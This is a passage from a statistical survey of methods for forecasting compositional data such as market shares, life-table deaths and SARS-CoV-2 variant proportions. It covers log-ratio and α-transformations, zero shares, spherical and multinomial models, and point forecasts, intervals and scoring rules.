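| Rare bin doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.62 | 0.0025 |

The doubling counts for about a sixth as much as the misplaced peak when measured by Aitchison distance, but only 1/300 as much when measured by Wasserstein distance. Fitting a method by minimizing Wasserstein distance would therefore put almost no weight on errors in the rare bin. That is a serious weakness if the bin records loan defaults or very large losses. Squaring the distances, as most of the quantile methods do, gives more weight to rare values that lie far from the rest, but not to rare values in the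 middle of the scale.

Subcompositional coherence is another argument for log-ratios, but it is weaker for histograms than for most compositions. *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data* (2026) points out that Aitchison developed his methods mainly for data in which some possible parts were missing, and that subcompositional coherence stops being important when all the parts are present. A histogram that covers the whole scale has all its parts. The choice of distance then depends mostly on whether the user cares more about relative changes or about movement along the scale.

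### Adding order to log-ratio models

Zheng and Chen mention adjacent-category logits as another possible link for ordered categories in their Dirichlet model. These compare each category with the next, as in ln(x₁/x₂) and ln(x₂/x₃). Adding the two gives ln(x₁/x₃), so a fixed invertible matrix converts adjacent logits into the usual alr coordinates. With unrestricted coefficients, the model is therefore equivalent to the one with alr coordinates and still does not use the order of the categories. Peyhardi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for regressions and conclude that such models are inappropriate for ordered data.

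Order can matter once the coefficients are restricted. In the bell-curve example, the log-ratio of each bin to the one below it rises by 1 per period. A model that gives all these log-ratios the same drift can describe the whole movement with one parameter, and shuffling the bins would make it a different model.

Cumulative logits, Zheng and Chen's other suggestion, use the order even without restrictions, because each one compares everything up to a boundary with everything beyond it. But extrapolating them doesn't necessarily continue a peak's movement across the bins. In the flat-floored example, linear extrapolation puts 0.849 in bin 2 and leaves 0.05 in bin 3, because the share at or below bin 2 was 0.85 in both periods and so its logit had no trend.

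Unrestricted cumulative logits can also cross, which implies a negative share. The Dirichlet version has the same problem. If the concentration is τ and Aⱼ is the sum of the first j Dirichlet parameters, the expected cumulative logit is ψ(Aⱼ) − ψ(τ − Aⱼ), where ψ is the digamma function. This increases with Aⱼ, so if the recursion puts the expected logits out of order, at least one Dirichlet parameter would have to be negative. When Peyhardi and colleagues fitted cumulative models to the data on dreams, some of the fits failed because of this problem.

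Smoothing all the cumulative logits with the same α prevents them from crossing, as it does for quantiles. In the Dirichlet model, though, the link builds the order of the categories only into the mean, and the covariances still don't reflect how far apart two bins are.

Sequential logits compare each bin with all the later ones combined. In a life table, they are the log-odds of dying at a given age among people who have survived to it. Any set of real numbers converts back to a valid composition, so the logits need not satisfy an ordering condition. Peyhardi and colleagues show that reversing the order of the bins changes the model. This is not a drawback for ages, which people pass through in one direction, but it can be for a histogram of returns, which has no natural end to start from.

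A simpler way to account for order is to smooth the shares across neighbouring bins before taking log-ratios. Suppose each bin keeps half its share and gives a quarter to each neighbour, and the end bins keep the quarter that would fall off the scale. The truth in the five-bin example becomes (0.05, 0.2375, 0.425, 0.2375, 0.05). Its Aitchison distance is 2.35 from the smoothed forecast with the peak in bin 2 and 3.61 from the one with the peak in bin 1, so the nearer miss has the smaller error. Smoothing also lowers the peak in the example from 0.80 to 0.425, so forecasts of smoothed shares will be too spread out if the true distribution has a sharp peak, such as retirements at the state pension age.

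A forecaster can instead leave the shares as they are and restrict which bins affect each other. If each bin's clr value depends only on the previous values of that bin and its two neighbours, 111 ages need 331 lag coefficients instead of the 12,100 in an unrestricted log-ratio VAR with one lag. Subtracting the average forecast keeps the clr values summing to zero, and the model needs no reference part. With the right coefficients, it can pass each bin's value to the next bin up, which would move the peak in the flat-floored example from bin 2 to bin 3. Estimating those coefficients still requires data in which peaks have moved, but if all the bins share the same three coefficients, movement anywhere on the scale helps to estimate them.

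## Zero and very small shares

Every log-ratio method described so far, including the one that links each bin to its neighbours, needs strictly positive shares, but real compositions often contain zeros. A small country may record no deaths at age 9 in some years, and a poll of 500 people may include no supporters of a minor party.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a forecaster might replace a zero with a small number. Using 0.001 instead of 0.00001 changes the log-ratio between that part and any other by ln 100, or about 4.6. With five parts, this moves the composition by an Aitchison distance of 4.12, which is more than the 3.92 from moving a peak of 0.80 to the next bin in the earlier example.

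The small value that replaces a zero can greatly change a forecast. Suppose a brand's share is 0 one year and 0.01 the next, and the forecaster extends its log-odds in a straight line. The forecast for the third year is 0.09 if 0.001 replaces the zero, but 0.91 if 0.00001 does.

Very small positive shares cause similar problems. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 changes the log-odds about as much as a rise from 0.01 to 0.50, so a few tiny shares can dominate the fit of a model that minimizes squared errors in log-ratios.

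Zeros also cause problems for Dirichlet models. For a part with mean share m, the density contains the factor x^(τm − 1), where τ is the concentration. A single observation of x = 0 therefore makes the likelihood zero if τm is above 1 and infinite if it is below 1. Replacing the zero with a small positive value makes the fit sensitive to the value chosen. If m is 0.05 and τ is 100, using 0.00001 instead of 0.001 lowers the log-likelihood by 18.4.

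Liu and Andrews (2024), in *Sequential change-point detection for compositional time series with exogenous variables*, describe a further problem with two-part series, for which the Dirichlet becomes the beta distribution. If the next mean depends on the log-odds of the latest share, a share very close to 0 or 1 can trap the series there or cause numerical overflow. One version of their model replaces any past share below a threshold c with c, and any above 1 − c with 1 − c. Franchi and Truquet (2023), in *Time series models on compact spaces*, also use bounded functions of past shares to model the relative abundance of species, but their models require every part to be positive.

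Replacing past shares below a threshold c with c keeps their log-odds finite, but the density still fails when the new observation is exactly zero. The choice of c matters in the same way as the choice of a replacement value, since lowering c from 0.01 to 0.001 changes the log-odds of a past zero from −4.6 to −6.9.

### Why a share is zero

A rounded zero is a positive share too small to show at the table's precision. If a report gives whole percentages, 0% means anything below 0.5%, so a small positive value is a reasonable guess for the true share.

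A sampling zero occurs when a part exists but the sample misses it. MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States*, give an example from COVID-19. Laboratories sequence a small sample of infections to estimate each variant's share. With three sequences from a state on one day, the only possible observed shares are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In the data available on 19 February 2025, California's latest week with any results contained a single sequence, so the other variants' shares appeared to have fallen to zero. A variant with a true share of 5% has a 60% chance of being absent from a sample of ten and a 0.6% chance with a sample of 100.

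The remaining kind is a structural zero, where the part doesn't exist, like a car brand before its launch. Any positive replacement is wrong, and the forecaster should leave the part out until it appears. Virus variants complicate this because biologists sometimes split an existing group. In April 2025, for example, they reclassified some 24D viruses as a new variant, 25B. MacArthur and colleagues score each forecast with the classification in force when teams made the forecast, so a later split doesn't count as an error. They also merge rare variants into an "other" category, which removes many zeros but means a variant gets no separate forecast until it is common enough.

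### Replacing zeros

Lim, Pathmanathan and Dabo-Niang (2026), in *Compositional data analysis for modelling and forecasting mortality using the α-transformation*, use multiplicative replacement on deaths by age in 31 European countries and regions. If a composition has w zeros, the rule is:

zero → δ, and positive share r → (1 − wδ) · r

With δ = 0.001, the composition (0.6, 0.4, 0) becomes (0.5994, 0.3996, 0.001). The parts still sum to one, and the ratio of the first to the second is still 1.5.

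They set δ to half the smallest positive death count in the data, divided by the year's total deaths. If the smallest count is one, δ is 0.00025 for a population with 2,000 deaths a year and 0.000001 for one with 500,000. A smaller δ makes sense for the larger population, where the absence of deaths at some age is stronger evidence of a low death rate.

Replacing zeros is simple and works with any log-ratio model, but the forecasts can depend heavily on the replacement value δ. A run of zeros replaced by the same value also looks almost constant, so the model may underestimate how uncertain that part is. A forecaster who uses replacement should at least repeat the forecast with several values of δ.

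### The α-transformation

Lim and colleagues compare log-ratios with a power transformation that Tsagris, Preston and Wood introduced in 2011. Here α is a power between 0 and 1, not a smoothing weight. The forecaster raises each share to the power α, closes the result and rescales it:

u = C(x₁^α, …, x_D^α)

z = (1/α) · H · (D · u − 1)

The 1 stands for a vector of ones, and H is a fixed matrix that turns the D values into D − 1 coordinates on perpendicular axes. The inverse is:

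x = C( (α · H′z + 1)^(1/α) )

As α approaches 0, z approaches the ilr coordinates. At α = 1, z is a linear function of the shares. For α between 0 and 1, zeros are allowed and small shares have less influence than in log-ratios. The table shows the value for the third part of (0.6, 0.4, 0), before multiplication by H, with and without zero replacement. The last column gives the square root, which a later method uses.

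| Third share | clr | α-transformation, α = 0.5 | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −4.13 | −1.87 | 0.032 |
| 0.00001 | −7.20 | −1.99 | 0.003 |
| 0 | undefined | −2.00 | 0 |

However, some forecasts of z match no composition. With α = 0.5, no part can have a value below −2. If a model forecasts −2.2, the inverse computes 0.5 × (−2.2) + 1 = −0.1 and squares it, which turns an impossible forecast into a positive share. With most other powers, the result is undefined. This is the problem of negative shares, which log-ratios avoid.

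To choose α, Lim and colleagues fitted their model to the years 1983 to 1997 and forecast the next four years. They then extended the fitting period one year at a time, for ten fits in all, and picked the α with the lowest average error. For women, the chosen α was 0 in five populations, 0.81 in West Germany and 0.99 in Belgium. In 11 of the 31 populations it was 0.1000 to four digits, which suggests that the search often stopped at a starting value instead of finding the best one.

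The model itself compresses the transformed life tables into a few age patterns and forecasts the weight of each with an ARIMA model. These are the average errors for women over 2011 to 2018, as percentages of all deaths:

| Error measure | α-transformation | clr |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.0880 | 0.0909 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.0522 | 0.0534 |

The α-transformation lowered the errors by 3.2% and 2.2%. It was at least as accurate as the clr in 20 of the 31 populations for women and 22 for men. It was more accurate above age 90 but slightly less accurate between about 80 and 90. Lim and colleagues chose between two ARIMA specifications based on their errors in the test years, so the reported errors of both methods are probably somewhat too low.

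These results don't show how well the α-transformation handles zeros, because Lim and colleagues replaced the zeros for both methods to make the comparison fair. Their model also divides each share by the geometric mean for that age over all years. If any of those shares is zero, the geometric mean is zero too, so data with zeros need a different way of centring.

### Compositions on a sphere

If a composition's shares sum to one, the squares of their square roots do too. The vector (√x₁, …, √x_D) is therefore a point on a sphere of radius one, in the region where no coordinate is negative. A zero share is a point on the edge of this region. The distance between two compositions is the angle between their points:

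θ = arccos( √(x₁y₁) + … + √(x_Dy_D) )

The square-root transformation, which maps a vector of shares to a point on a sphere, places a zero and a tiny share close together. Replacing the zero in (0.6, 0.4, 0) with 0.001 moves the point by 0.032 radians, and replacing it with 0.00001 moves it by 0.003.

Points on a sphere can't be added like ordinary vectors, because the sum would usually lie off the sphere. Zhu and Müller (2022), in *Spherical Autoregressive Models, With Application to Distributional and Compositional Time Series*, model the rotations between points instead. Let u be the starting point, v the end point and θ the angle between them. If w is the direction from u towards v, at right angles to u, the rotation has the matrix:

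R = θ · Q, where Q = wu′ − uw′

Matrices of this kind can be added and averaged. To apply the rotation, the forecaster multiplies a point by exp(R) = I + sin θ · Q + (1 − cos θ) · Q², where I is the identity matrix. In the basic model, R(t) is the rotation from the average composition to the one at time t, and with one lag it follows:

R(t) − R̄ = a · [R(t − 1) − R̄] + error

Here R̄ is the average of the rotations and a is a single number, regardless of the number of parts. For series with a trend, another version uses the rotation from each observation to the next. The forecaster predicts the next rotation, applies it to the average or to the latest observation, and squares the coordinates to get shares.

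With two parts, the sphere is a circle and each rotation is a change of angle. A brand with a share of 0.25 is at 30 degrees, since sin² 30° = 0.25. If its share falls to 0.10, the angle falls to 18.4 degrees. Repeating that change gives 6.9 degrees and a share of 0.014. A third such change gives −4.7 degrees, which is outside the permitted region. Squaring the coordinate would give a share of 0.007, as if the share had fallen to zero and then risen.

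Zhu and Müller correct such forecasts in one of two ways. In the basic model, they stop the rotation at the edge of the permitted region. In the model of changes, stopping early could leave the forecast almost at the latest observation, so they move it to the nearest permitted point. Both corrections give the brand a forecast of exactly zero, which is too confident if the brand still has a few customers. The brand can recover later because a rotation can move a point away from the edge, whereas smoothing log-ratios keeps a part at zero forever.

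They applied the two-lag model of changes to three groups of US electricity sources: coal and petroleum, natural gas, and nuclear and renewables. The model, fitted to data from 2005–2018, forecast the 2019 mix with an error of 0.0223 radians, or at most about 2.2 percentage points for any one group. This single forecast was not compared with another method, and none of the three shares was close to zero, so it is more a demonstration than a test.

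Zhu and Müller also object that log-ratios require an arbitrary baseline part, but the choice of baseline doesn't affect forecasts from an unrestricted VAR. *The projected dynamic linear model for time series on the sphere* (2023) presents a state-space alternative for data on a sphere, which can also be applied to shares after taking their square roots.

### Modelling the counts

When the shares come from a sample, the forecaster can keep the original counts. A multinomial model gives counts c₁, …, c_D a probability proportional to:

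p₁^c₁ · p₂^c₂ · … · p_D^c_D

The p's are hidden shares, and their log-ratios change over time. A count of zero contributes a factor of p⁰ = 1, so the likelihood is still defined. If ten sequences include none of a certain variant, the likelihood is (1 − p)^10, which is 0.990 for a hidden share of 0.001 and 0.9999 for one of 0.00001, so the data barely distinguish the two shares. After 10,000 sequences with none of the variant, the likelihoods are 0.00005 and 0.90, and the larger share is no longer plausible.

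The hidden log-ratios can follow a state-space model, and *Scalable Inference for Bayesian Multinomial Logistic-Normal Dynamic Linear Models* cites a 1997 paper by Cargnoni, Müller and West as an early example. Forecasters of virus variants often use a simpler version, multinomial logistic regression, in which each log-ratio changes linearly over time. This means that the variants' growth rates relative to one another are constant.

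*Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency* (Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford, 2024) tested the regression on eight countries in 2022. It reconstructed the data available on the 1st and 15th of each month and forecast 30 days ahead. The comparison method repeats the average of the latest seven days with data. Errors are in percentage points.

| Country | Mean error, latest average | Mean error, regression | Median error, regression |
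|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 13.9 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| Australia | 15.9 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| United States | 13.1 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| South Africa | 21.4 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| Japan | 17.5 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Brazil | 26.8 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| Vietnam | 33.2 | 11.6 | 1.1 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 38.6 | 12.0 | 1.9 |

The regression cut the mean error by at least half in every country. The median errors are much lower than the means, probably because many forecasts concern variants that stay close to zero. The large errors matter more, and Abousamra and colleagues link them to new variants, whose estimated growth rates often changed sharply in the first one to three weeks. Using counts prevents zeros from disrupting the calculation, but the data still contain little information about a variant that laboratories have rarely detected.

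More sequences make these forecasts more accurate, up to a point. Abousamra and colleagues removed sequences at random from British and Danish data and found that 1,000 a week were fully sufficient and 200 were largely sufficient. Forecast errors were much smaller for South Africa, which had a median of 173 sequences from the previous 30 days, than for Vietnam, which had 31.

If a place has no sequences of a variant, the likelihood alone would push the variant's estimated share to zero and its log-ratio to minus infinity. Hierarchical models avoid this by using information from other places, assuming that a variant's growth rates in different places vary around a common average. In the comparison by Abousamra and colleagues, this barely changed the errors for Britain and the United States but greatly reduced them for Vietnam and Trinidad and Tobago.

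Real counts often vary more than a multinomial allows, for example when one laboratory submits a batch from a single outbreak. A Dirichlet-multinomial model adds this variation by drawing the shares behind each set of counts from a Dirichlet distribution. *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) tested multinomial and Dirichlet-multinomial models on US states with 106 weekly forecast dates from August 2022 to August 2024. Each forecast covered the forecast date, the next ten days and the previous 31 days, for which many results had not yet arrived. The table gives the mean energy score, which measures the error of a whole forecast distribution, so lower is better. The models also differ in the shape of the log-ratio trend and in how its coefficients vary between states.

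| Trend | Variation between states | Multinomial | Dirichlet-multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Same for all variants | 2.275 | 2.194 |
| Straight line | Separate for each variant | 2.284 | 2.203 |
| Straight line | Correlated between variants | 2.277 | 2.195 |
| Cubic curve | Same for all variants | 3.046 | 2.070 |
| Cubic curve | Separate for each variant | 2.104 | 2.050 |
| Cubic curve | Correlated between variants | 2.056 | 1.998 |

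A single straight-line multinomial regression for the whole country scored 2.739. The Dirichlet-multinomial was better in all six pairs, usually by 3% to 4%. The differences were much smaller for point forecasts, where the best model had a Brier score (a measure of squared error) of 0.261, against 0.268 for the national regression.

This advantage over a national model did not hold in live forecasting. From October 2024 to June 2025, MacArthur and colleagues found that a hierarchical model and a national regression scored almost the same in states other than California, with ratios of 1.003 for point forecasts and 0.99 for whole distributions. Sequencing had declined sharply by then, and Idaho, Maine and Nebraska each contributed one sequence in over nine months. With so little data, separate state trends could add little. The national regression also used only the latest 50 days of data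 instead of 150, which may have improved its forecasts.

The main limit of these methods is that they need counts from a sample. A published table of percentages without sample sizes doesn't provide those counts, and an electricity mix measured in kilowatt-hours has no sample size.

### Empty bins on a scale

For ordered categories, an empty bin is not a problem for the Wasserstein distance. The cumulative function is flat across the bin, and the quantile function jumps over it. If 0.001 of the mass moves into the bin from its neighbour, the 1-Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is 0.001 times the distance between the two bins. If 0.00001 moves, it is a hundredth of that. Wasserstein autoregression and exponential smoothing therefore don't need zeros to be replaced with small positive values.

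The log quantile density transform does worse, because it takes the logarithm of a density that is zero in an empty bin. The cumulative logit method has trouble mainly at the ends of the scale. *Constructing prediction intervals for the age distribution of deaths* mentions zero counts as a weakness of the clr and presents the cumulative method as an alternative. This method works when the empty ages lie between ages with deaths, but if a small country records no deaths above age 105, the cumulative share reaches one there and every logit from that age on is infinite. An empty bin in the middle gives two neighbouring logits the same value, which increases the risk of a negative forecast share.

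Averaging quantiles can also put mass into a bin that should stay empty. In the two simplified life tables, nobody died at age 40, but averaging quantiles predicted deaths at that age.

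## Point forecasts, intervals and scores for proportions

Every method for compositions has some kind of average built in, and the choice of average affects the method's point forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks next year's composition is equally likely to be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

### Three averages and the losses they minimise

| Average | Result | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
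| Closed geometric mean | 0.339, 0.322, 0.339 | Log-ratio models with the plain inverse |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | Dirichlet means, smoothing of raw shares |
| Quantile average | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 at positions 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3 | Wasserstein autoregression and smoothing |

The closed geometric mean raises the middle share above 0.3, even though it is 0.3 in both compositions. The same happens in a smoothing step on log-ratios. The quantile average treats the parts as positions 1, 2 and 3 on a scale. The ranks from 0.2 to 0.5 are at position 1 in one composition and position 2 in the other, so their average is 1.5.

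Each of these is an ordinary mean in some set of coordinates: the shares themselves, their clr values or their quantiles. An ordinary mean minimises the average squared distance in its own coordinates. The arithmetic mean therefore minimises expected squared error, the closed geometric mean minimises expected squared Aitchison distance, and the quantile average minimises expected squared Wasserstein distance. These are the expected losses in the example:

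| Forecast | Squared error | Squared Aitchison distance | Squared Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed geometric mean | 0.0457 | 0.420 | 0.30 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.0450 | 0.427 | 0.30 |
| Quantile average | – | – | 0.15 |

The quantile average has no entry in two columns because 0.6 of its mass lies between the categories. Splitting that mass equally between the neighbouring categories gives the arithmetic mean (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) and doubles the Wasserstein loss to 0.30.

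Averaging in other coordinates gives different results. Averaging cumulative logits gives one third for each part, and the midpoint on the sphere of square roots gives 0.345, 0.310 and 0.345.

The differences are small here but can be much larger. For (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), the middle share is 0.01 in the arithmetic mean and 0.048 in the closed geometric mean, while the quantile average puts 0.96 of the mass at position 2. The quantile average is a sensible forecast if a peak is moving along a scale, but it makes no sense for parts with no natural order, such as three car brands.

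### From log-ratios back to shares

A log-ratio model with normal errors implies a logistic-normal distribution for the future shares. Applying the inverse transform to the forecast log-ratios gives the centre of that distribution in log-ratio terms. Brunsdon and Smith call the result the "naive" forecast. It is not the mean share, which is the forecast that minimises expected squared error.

The two differ because the inverse transform is curved. Suppose a brand's forecast log-odds correspond to a share of 0.05. Raising the log-odds by 1 gives a share of 0.125 and lowering them by 1 gives 0.019. The average of those two shares is 0.072, well above 0.05. With normal errors, the mean share depends on the standard error of the log-odds:

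| Standard error of log-odds | Plain inverse | Mean share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| 0.54 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.134 |

The standard errors of 0.3 and 0.54 are those of the earlier smoothing example at one year and ten years ahead. With two parts, a share p and a standard error σ, the gap is roughly:

½ · σ² · p · (1 − p) · (1 − 2p)

The correction from the plain inverse of the log-ratio transform to the mean is zero at a share of one half and moves every other share towards one half. It grows with the variance, so it matters most for small shares in volatile markets at long horizons. A firm that multiplies a forecast share by a known market size to get expected revenue needs the mean. At a standard error of 1, the plain inverse would make its revenue forecast almost a third too low.

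The gap is negligible in the Australian labour-force data. The published error covariances imply a correction of about 0.003 percentage points to the unemployed share one month ahead. Brunsdon and Smith therefore decided that a more sophisticated calculation would barely improve accuracy.

The mean share has no closed formula, although the mean ratio of two shares does. If the forecast log-ratio of part i to part j is r and its error variance is v, the mean of xᵢ/xⱼ is exp(r + v/2). For the mean share, Brunsdon and Smith suggest quadrature, which approximates the integral numerically using a set of points. For two parts, *The logistic-normal integral and the moments of the logistic-normal distribution* (2026) uses either a series or interpolation between exact values on a grid. *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution* (2026) gives another series for two parts.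 Its terms contain exponentials that grow without limit, but each multiplies a normal probability that shrinks faster, so the calculation stays stable. With many parts, the easiest method is to simulate log-ratios, convert each draw to shares and average the results.

With two parts, the plain inverse gives the median share, which is a better summary than the mean when the user's loss is proportional to the absolute error. Brunsdon and Smith also repeat Aitchison's warning that the mean can fall where there is little probability. For example, if the log-odds are centred on zero with a standard error of 3, the mean share is 0.5, but the share has only an 11% chance of being between 0.4 and 0.6 and a 46% chance of being below 0.1 or above 0.9.

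Forecasters sometimes report one kind of average but score it with a loss that a different average minimizes. In their study of renewable energy, Katz and Maierhofer used the arithmetic mean of the simulated shares as the point forecast and measured its error with the Aitchison distance. If the simulations described the future correctly, their closed geometric mean would have had a smaller expected squared Aitchison distance from the outcome.

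### Probabilities of a fixed event

The betting prices in a nomination race form a composition, but coherence limits how a forecaster should expect them to change. If an analyst gives a candidate a 60% chance today but expects to give 70% next week, the analyst already has a reason to think 60% is too low and should raise it now. A coherent forecaster's probability today therefore equals the expected value of tomorrow's probability. A series with this property is called a martingale.

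The argument requires the event to stay the same. It applies to the winner of a particular election, but not to the chance of a recession in the next twelve months, because that period moves forward every month. It also doesn't apply to vote shares or market shares, which can have predictable trends.

If the log-odds follow a random walk without drift, the probability is not a martingale. From a probability of 0.9, equally likely steps of plus and minus 1 in log-odds lead to 0.961 and 0.768, which average about 0.864. Over longer horizons the average moves towards 0.5, whatever the starting probability.

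There are two ways to repair the walk. One is to make the upward step more likely, with a probability of about 0.68. The other is to keep the steps equally likely and add an upward drift of about 0.37 to the log-odds. Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026), in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, derive the drift for probabilities that change continuously. If the log-odds have variance σ² per unit of time, it is:

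drift of log-odds = σ² · (p − ½)

At p = 0.9 and σ = 1, the drift is 0.4, close to the value for discrete steps. The drift raises the log-odds of likely events and lowers those of unlikely ones. *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2025) extends the formula to log-odds that jump when news arrives.

Correcting the back-transformation would make the forecast worse here, because the model omits the drift. Under the driftless walk, the plain inverse gives the correct forecast of 0.9, while the mean share is 0.864, which is too low. With the drift included, the mean share is 0.9 and the plain inverse is too high.

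*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the martingale property to test whether a series of probabilities is coherent. It defines movement as the sum of squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

Their example is the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both give heads. It starts at 1/4, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to 0 and stays there, so movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, so movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average of 1/16 and 5/16 is 3/16, as the rule requires.

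The driftless walk fails this test. Starting from 0.9, its expected movement over one step is 0.011, but its expected uncertainty rises from 0.090 to 0.108. If the upward step instead has probability 0.68, the expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.008.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of real forecasts:

- More than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their probabilities moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified.
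- An algorithm gave the home team's chance of winning during baseball games from 2006 to 2010. Its uncertainty fell slightly more than its movement justified.
- Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair came close to equality, after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

Excess movement means that probabilities tend to fall back towards one half. A forecaster predicting an individual's stated probabilities might therefore include some pull towards one half, but should estimate it from the data instead of accepting the pull that a driftless log-odds walk produces. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the same equality to examine whether excess movement depends on the strength of the news.

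For betting prices, today's vector is hard to beat as a point forecast, so it is more useful to forecast how far prices will move. Today's prices are exactly the best point forecast only under assumptions about traders. Moallemi and colleagues assume a zero interest rate and probabilities that already include any adjustment for risk.

### Regions for the composition and intervals for single shares

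A 95% region for the whole composition should contain all the shares together 95% of the time, whereas a 95% interval for one share applies only to that share. If each of ten shares has a 95% interval, the chance that all ten intervals contain their shares could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the errors are related.

Brunsdon and Smith map an ellipse of log-ratios onto the simplex to get a joint region, but this relies on normal errors. Amaral, Cabezas and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Compositional Data*, calibrate joint regions on past errors instead. Conformal prediction fits a model to part of the data, measures how unusual each remaining observation is under the model, and uses a high quantile of those measurements as the limit for new observations. The paper's model is a Dirichlet regression, in which the mean shares depend on explanatory variables.

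One version finds each share's position in its own forecast distribution, converts it to a standard normal value and records the largest absolute value across the shares. The region is then a box of jointly calibrated intervals, one for each share. Another version uses the Dirichlet density to measure how unusual a composition is, so the region contains the compositions with the highest density. Because that region has no simple formula, Amaral and colleagues first enclose it by setting a minimum for each share, then check a fine grid of points inside the enclosure.

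They tested 90% regions on simulated three-part data. The areas below are fractions of the whole triangle, for a concentration of about 20.

| Average shares | Method | Coverage | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | Box of intervals | 90.1% | 0.243 |
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | Minimum shares only | 94.7% | 0.322 |
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | Grid | 90.3% | 0.234 |
| 0.308, 0.049, 0.643 | Box of intervals | 88.8% | 0.096 |
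| 0.308, 0.049, 0.643 | Minimum shares only | 96.1% | 0.691 |
| 0.308, 0.049, 0.643 | Grid | 89.4% | 0.054 |

The box is a good compromise when the shares are similar, because it is only slightly larger than the grid region and its limits are easy to report. With one small share, the grid region is almost half the size of the box. The minimum shares alone fail badly in that case, probably because the small part's mean times the concentration is about 1. When this product is below 1, the Dirichlet density rises towards the edge of the triangle, and the derivation of the minimum shares no longer holds.

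Conformal coverage is guaranteed only if the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A series with a trend violates this condition.

*Constructing prediction intervals for the age distribution of deaths* compares two ways of setting a symmetric interval at each age, using Japanese life tables from 1975 to 2022 split into 16 years each for fitting, calibration and testing. The scaled method multiplies the standard deviation of the calibration errors at that age by a factor chosen so that the intervals cover the intended fraction of those errors. The conformal method uses a quantile of the absolute calibration errors at that age.

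The table gives results for 95% intervals from the model that separates a trend common to both sexes from a remainder for each sex. The interval score is the width of the interval plus, when the outcome falls outside it, 40 times the outcome's distance from the nearest endpoint. Lower scores are better, and the units are deaths per 100,000.

| Data and transform | Coverage, scaled | Coverage, conformal | Score, scaled | Score, conformal |
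|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, cumulative logit | 94.8% | 86.9% | 455 | 410 |
| Women, clr | 95.4% | 88.6% | 453 | 336 |
| Men, cumulative logit | 92.1% | 78.4% | 457 | 501 |
| Men, clr | 93.9% | 85.3% | 460 | 369 |

The scaled intervals have much better coverage, but the conformal intervals score better in three of the four rows. The conformal intervals' misses must have been small enough for their narrower widths to compensate. Someone who has promised regulators 95% coverage should still choose the scaled intervals.

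The conformal intervals were unlikely to reach 95% coverage. The formal guarantee at that level needs at least 19 calibration errors, and there are at most 16, falling to two at a horizon of 15 years. The scaling factor is about 2 at a horizon of one year, but at 15 years it reaches 11.8 for women and 18.6 for men in one of the models. Both methods also add the same amount to the forecast share as they subtract from it, so the lower limit can be negative at ages when few people die.

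Shang (2025), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for the age distribution of life-table death counts*, avoids negative limits by simulating in clr coordinates. The method forecasts the weights of a few age patterns, adds forecast errors drawn at random from the past, and adds a randomly chosen past residual curve. It converts each of 1,000 simulated curves back to deaths and takes quantiles at every age. Shang compared it with an older bootstrap over the last 20 years of Australian and British data. These are the average coverages of 80% intervals, with six patterns in each stage of the model:

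| Data | Shang's bootstrap | Older bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Australian women | 73.3% | 97.2% |
| Australian men | 82.2% | 89.7% |
| British women | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| British men | 84.3% | 84.2% |

The older intervals were far too wide for women. Coverage for Shang's intervals was closer to 80% in three of the four rows, but it depended on the number of patterns. With one pattern per stage instead of six, coverage for British men fell to 56.2%.

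All these life-table intervals are pointwise, and their coverage figures are averages over ages. An 80% average could combine ages at which the interval almost always contains the outcome with others at which it often misses. A pension fund that needs a band for the entire curve could construct it in the same way as the box of intervals, by recording each simulated curve's largest standardised deviation across ages and calibrating the band's width to those maxima.

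### Scoring a predicted vector against a realised one

When the outcome is itself a composition, such as next year's market shares, a score can compare two vectors directly. Let p be the forecast and y the outcome, with cumulative shares Pₖ and Yₖ up to category k:

- Squared error is Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².
- Aitchison distance is the straight-line distance between the clr values of p and y.
- Kullback–Leibler divergence is Σ yᵢ · ln(yᵢ/pᵢ).
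- The ranked probability score is Σ (Pₖ − Yₖ)², which uses the order of the categories.
- Wasserstein distance, with unsquared distances and categories one unit apart, is Σ |Pₖ − Yₖ|.

Take an outcome of (0.60, 0.38, 0.02). Forecast A is (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) and Forecast B is (0.52, 0.46, 0.02).

| Score | Forecast A | Forecast B | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0018 | 0.0128 | A |
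| Aitchison distance | 0.784 | 0.237 | B |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.0129 | 0.0133 | A, barely |
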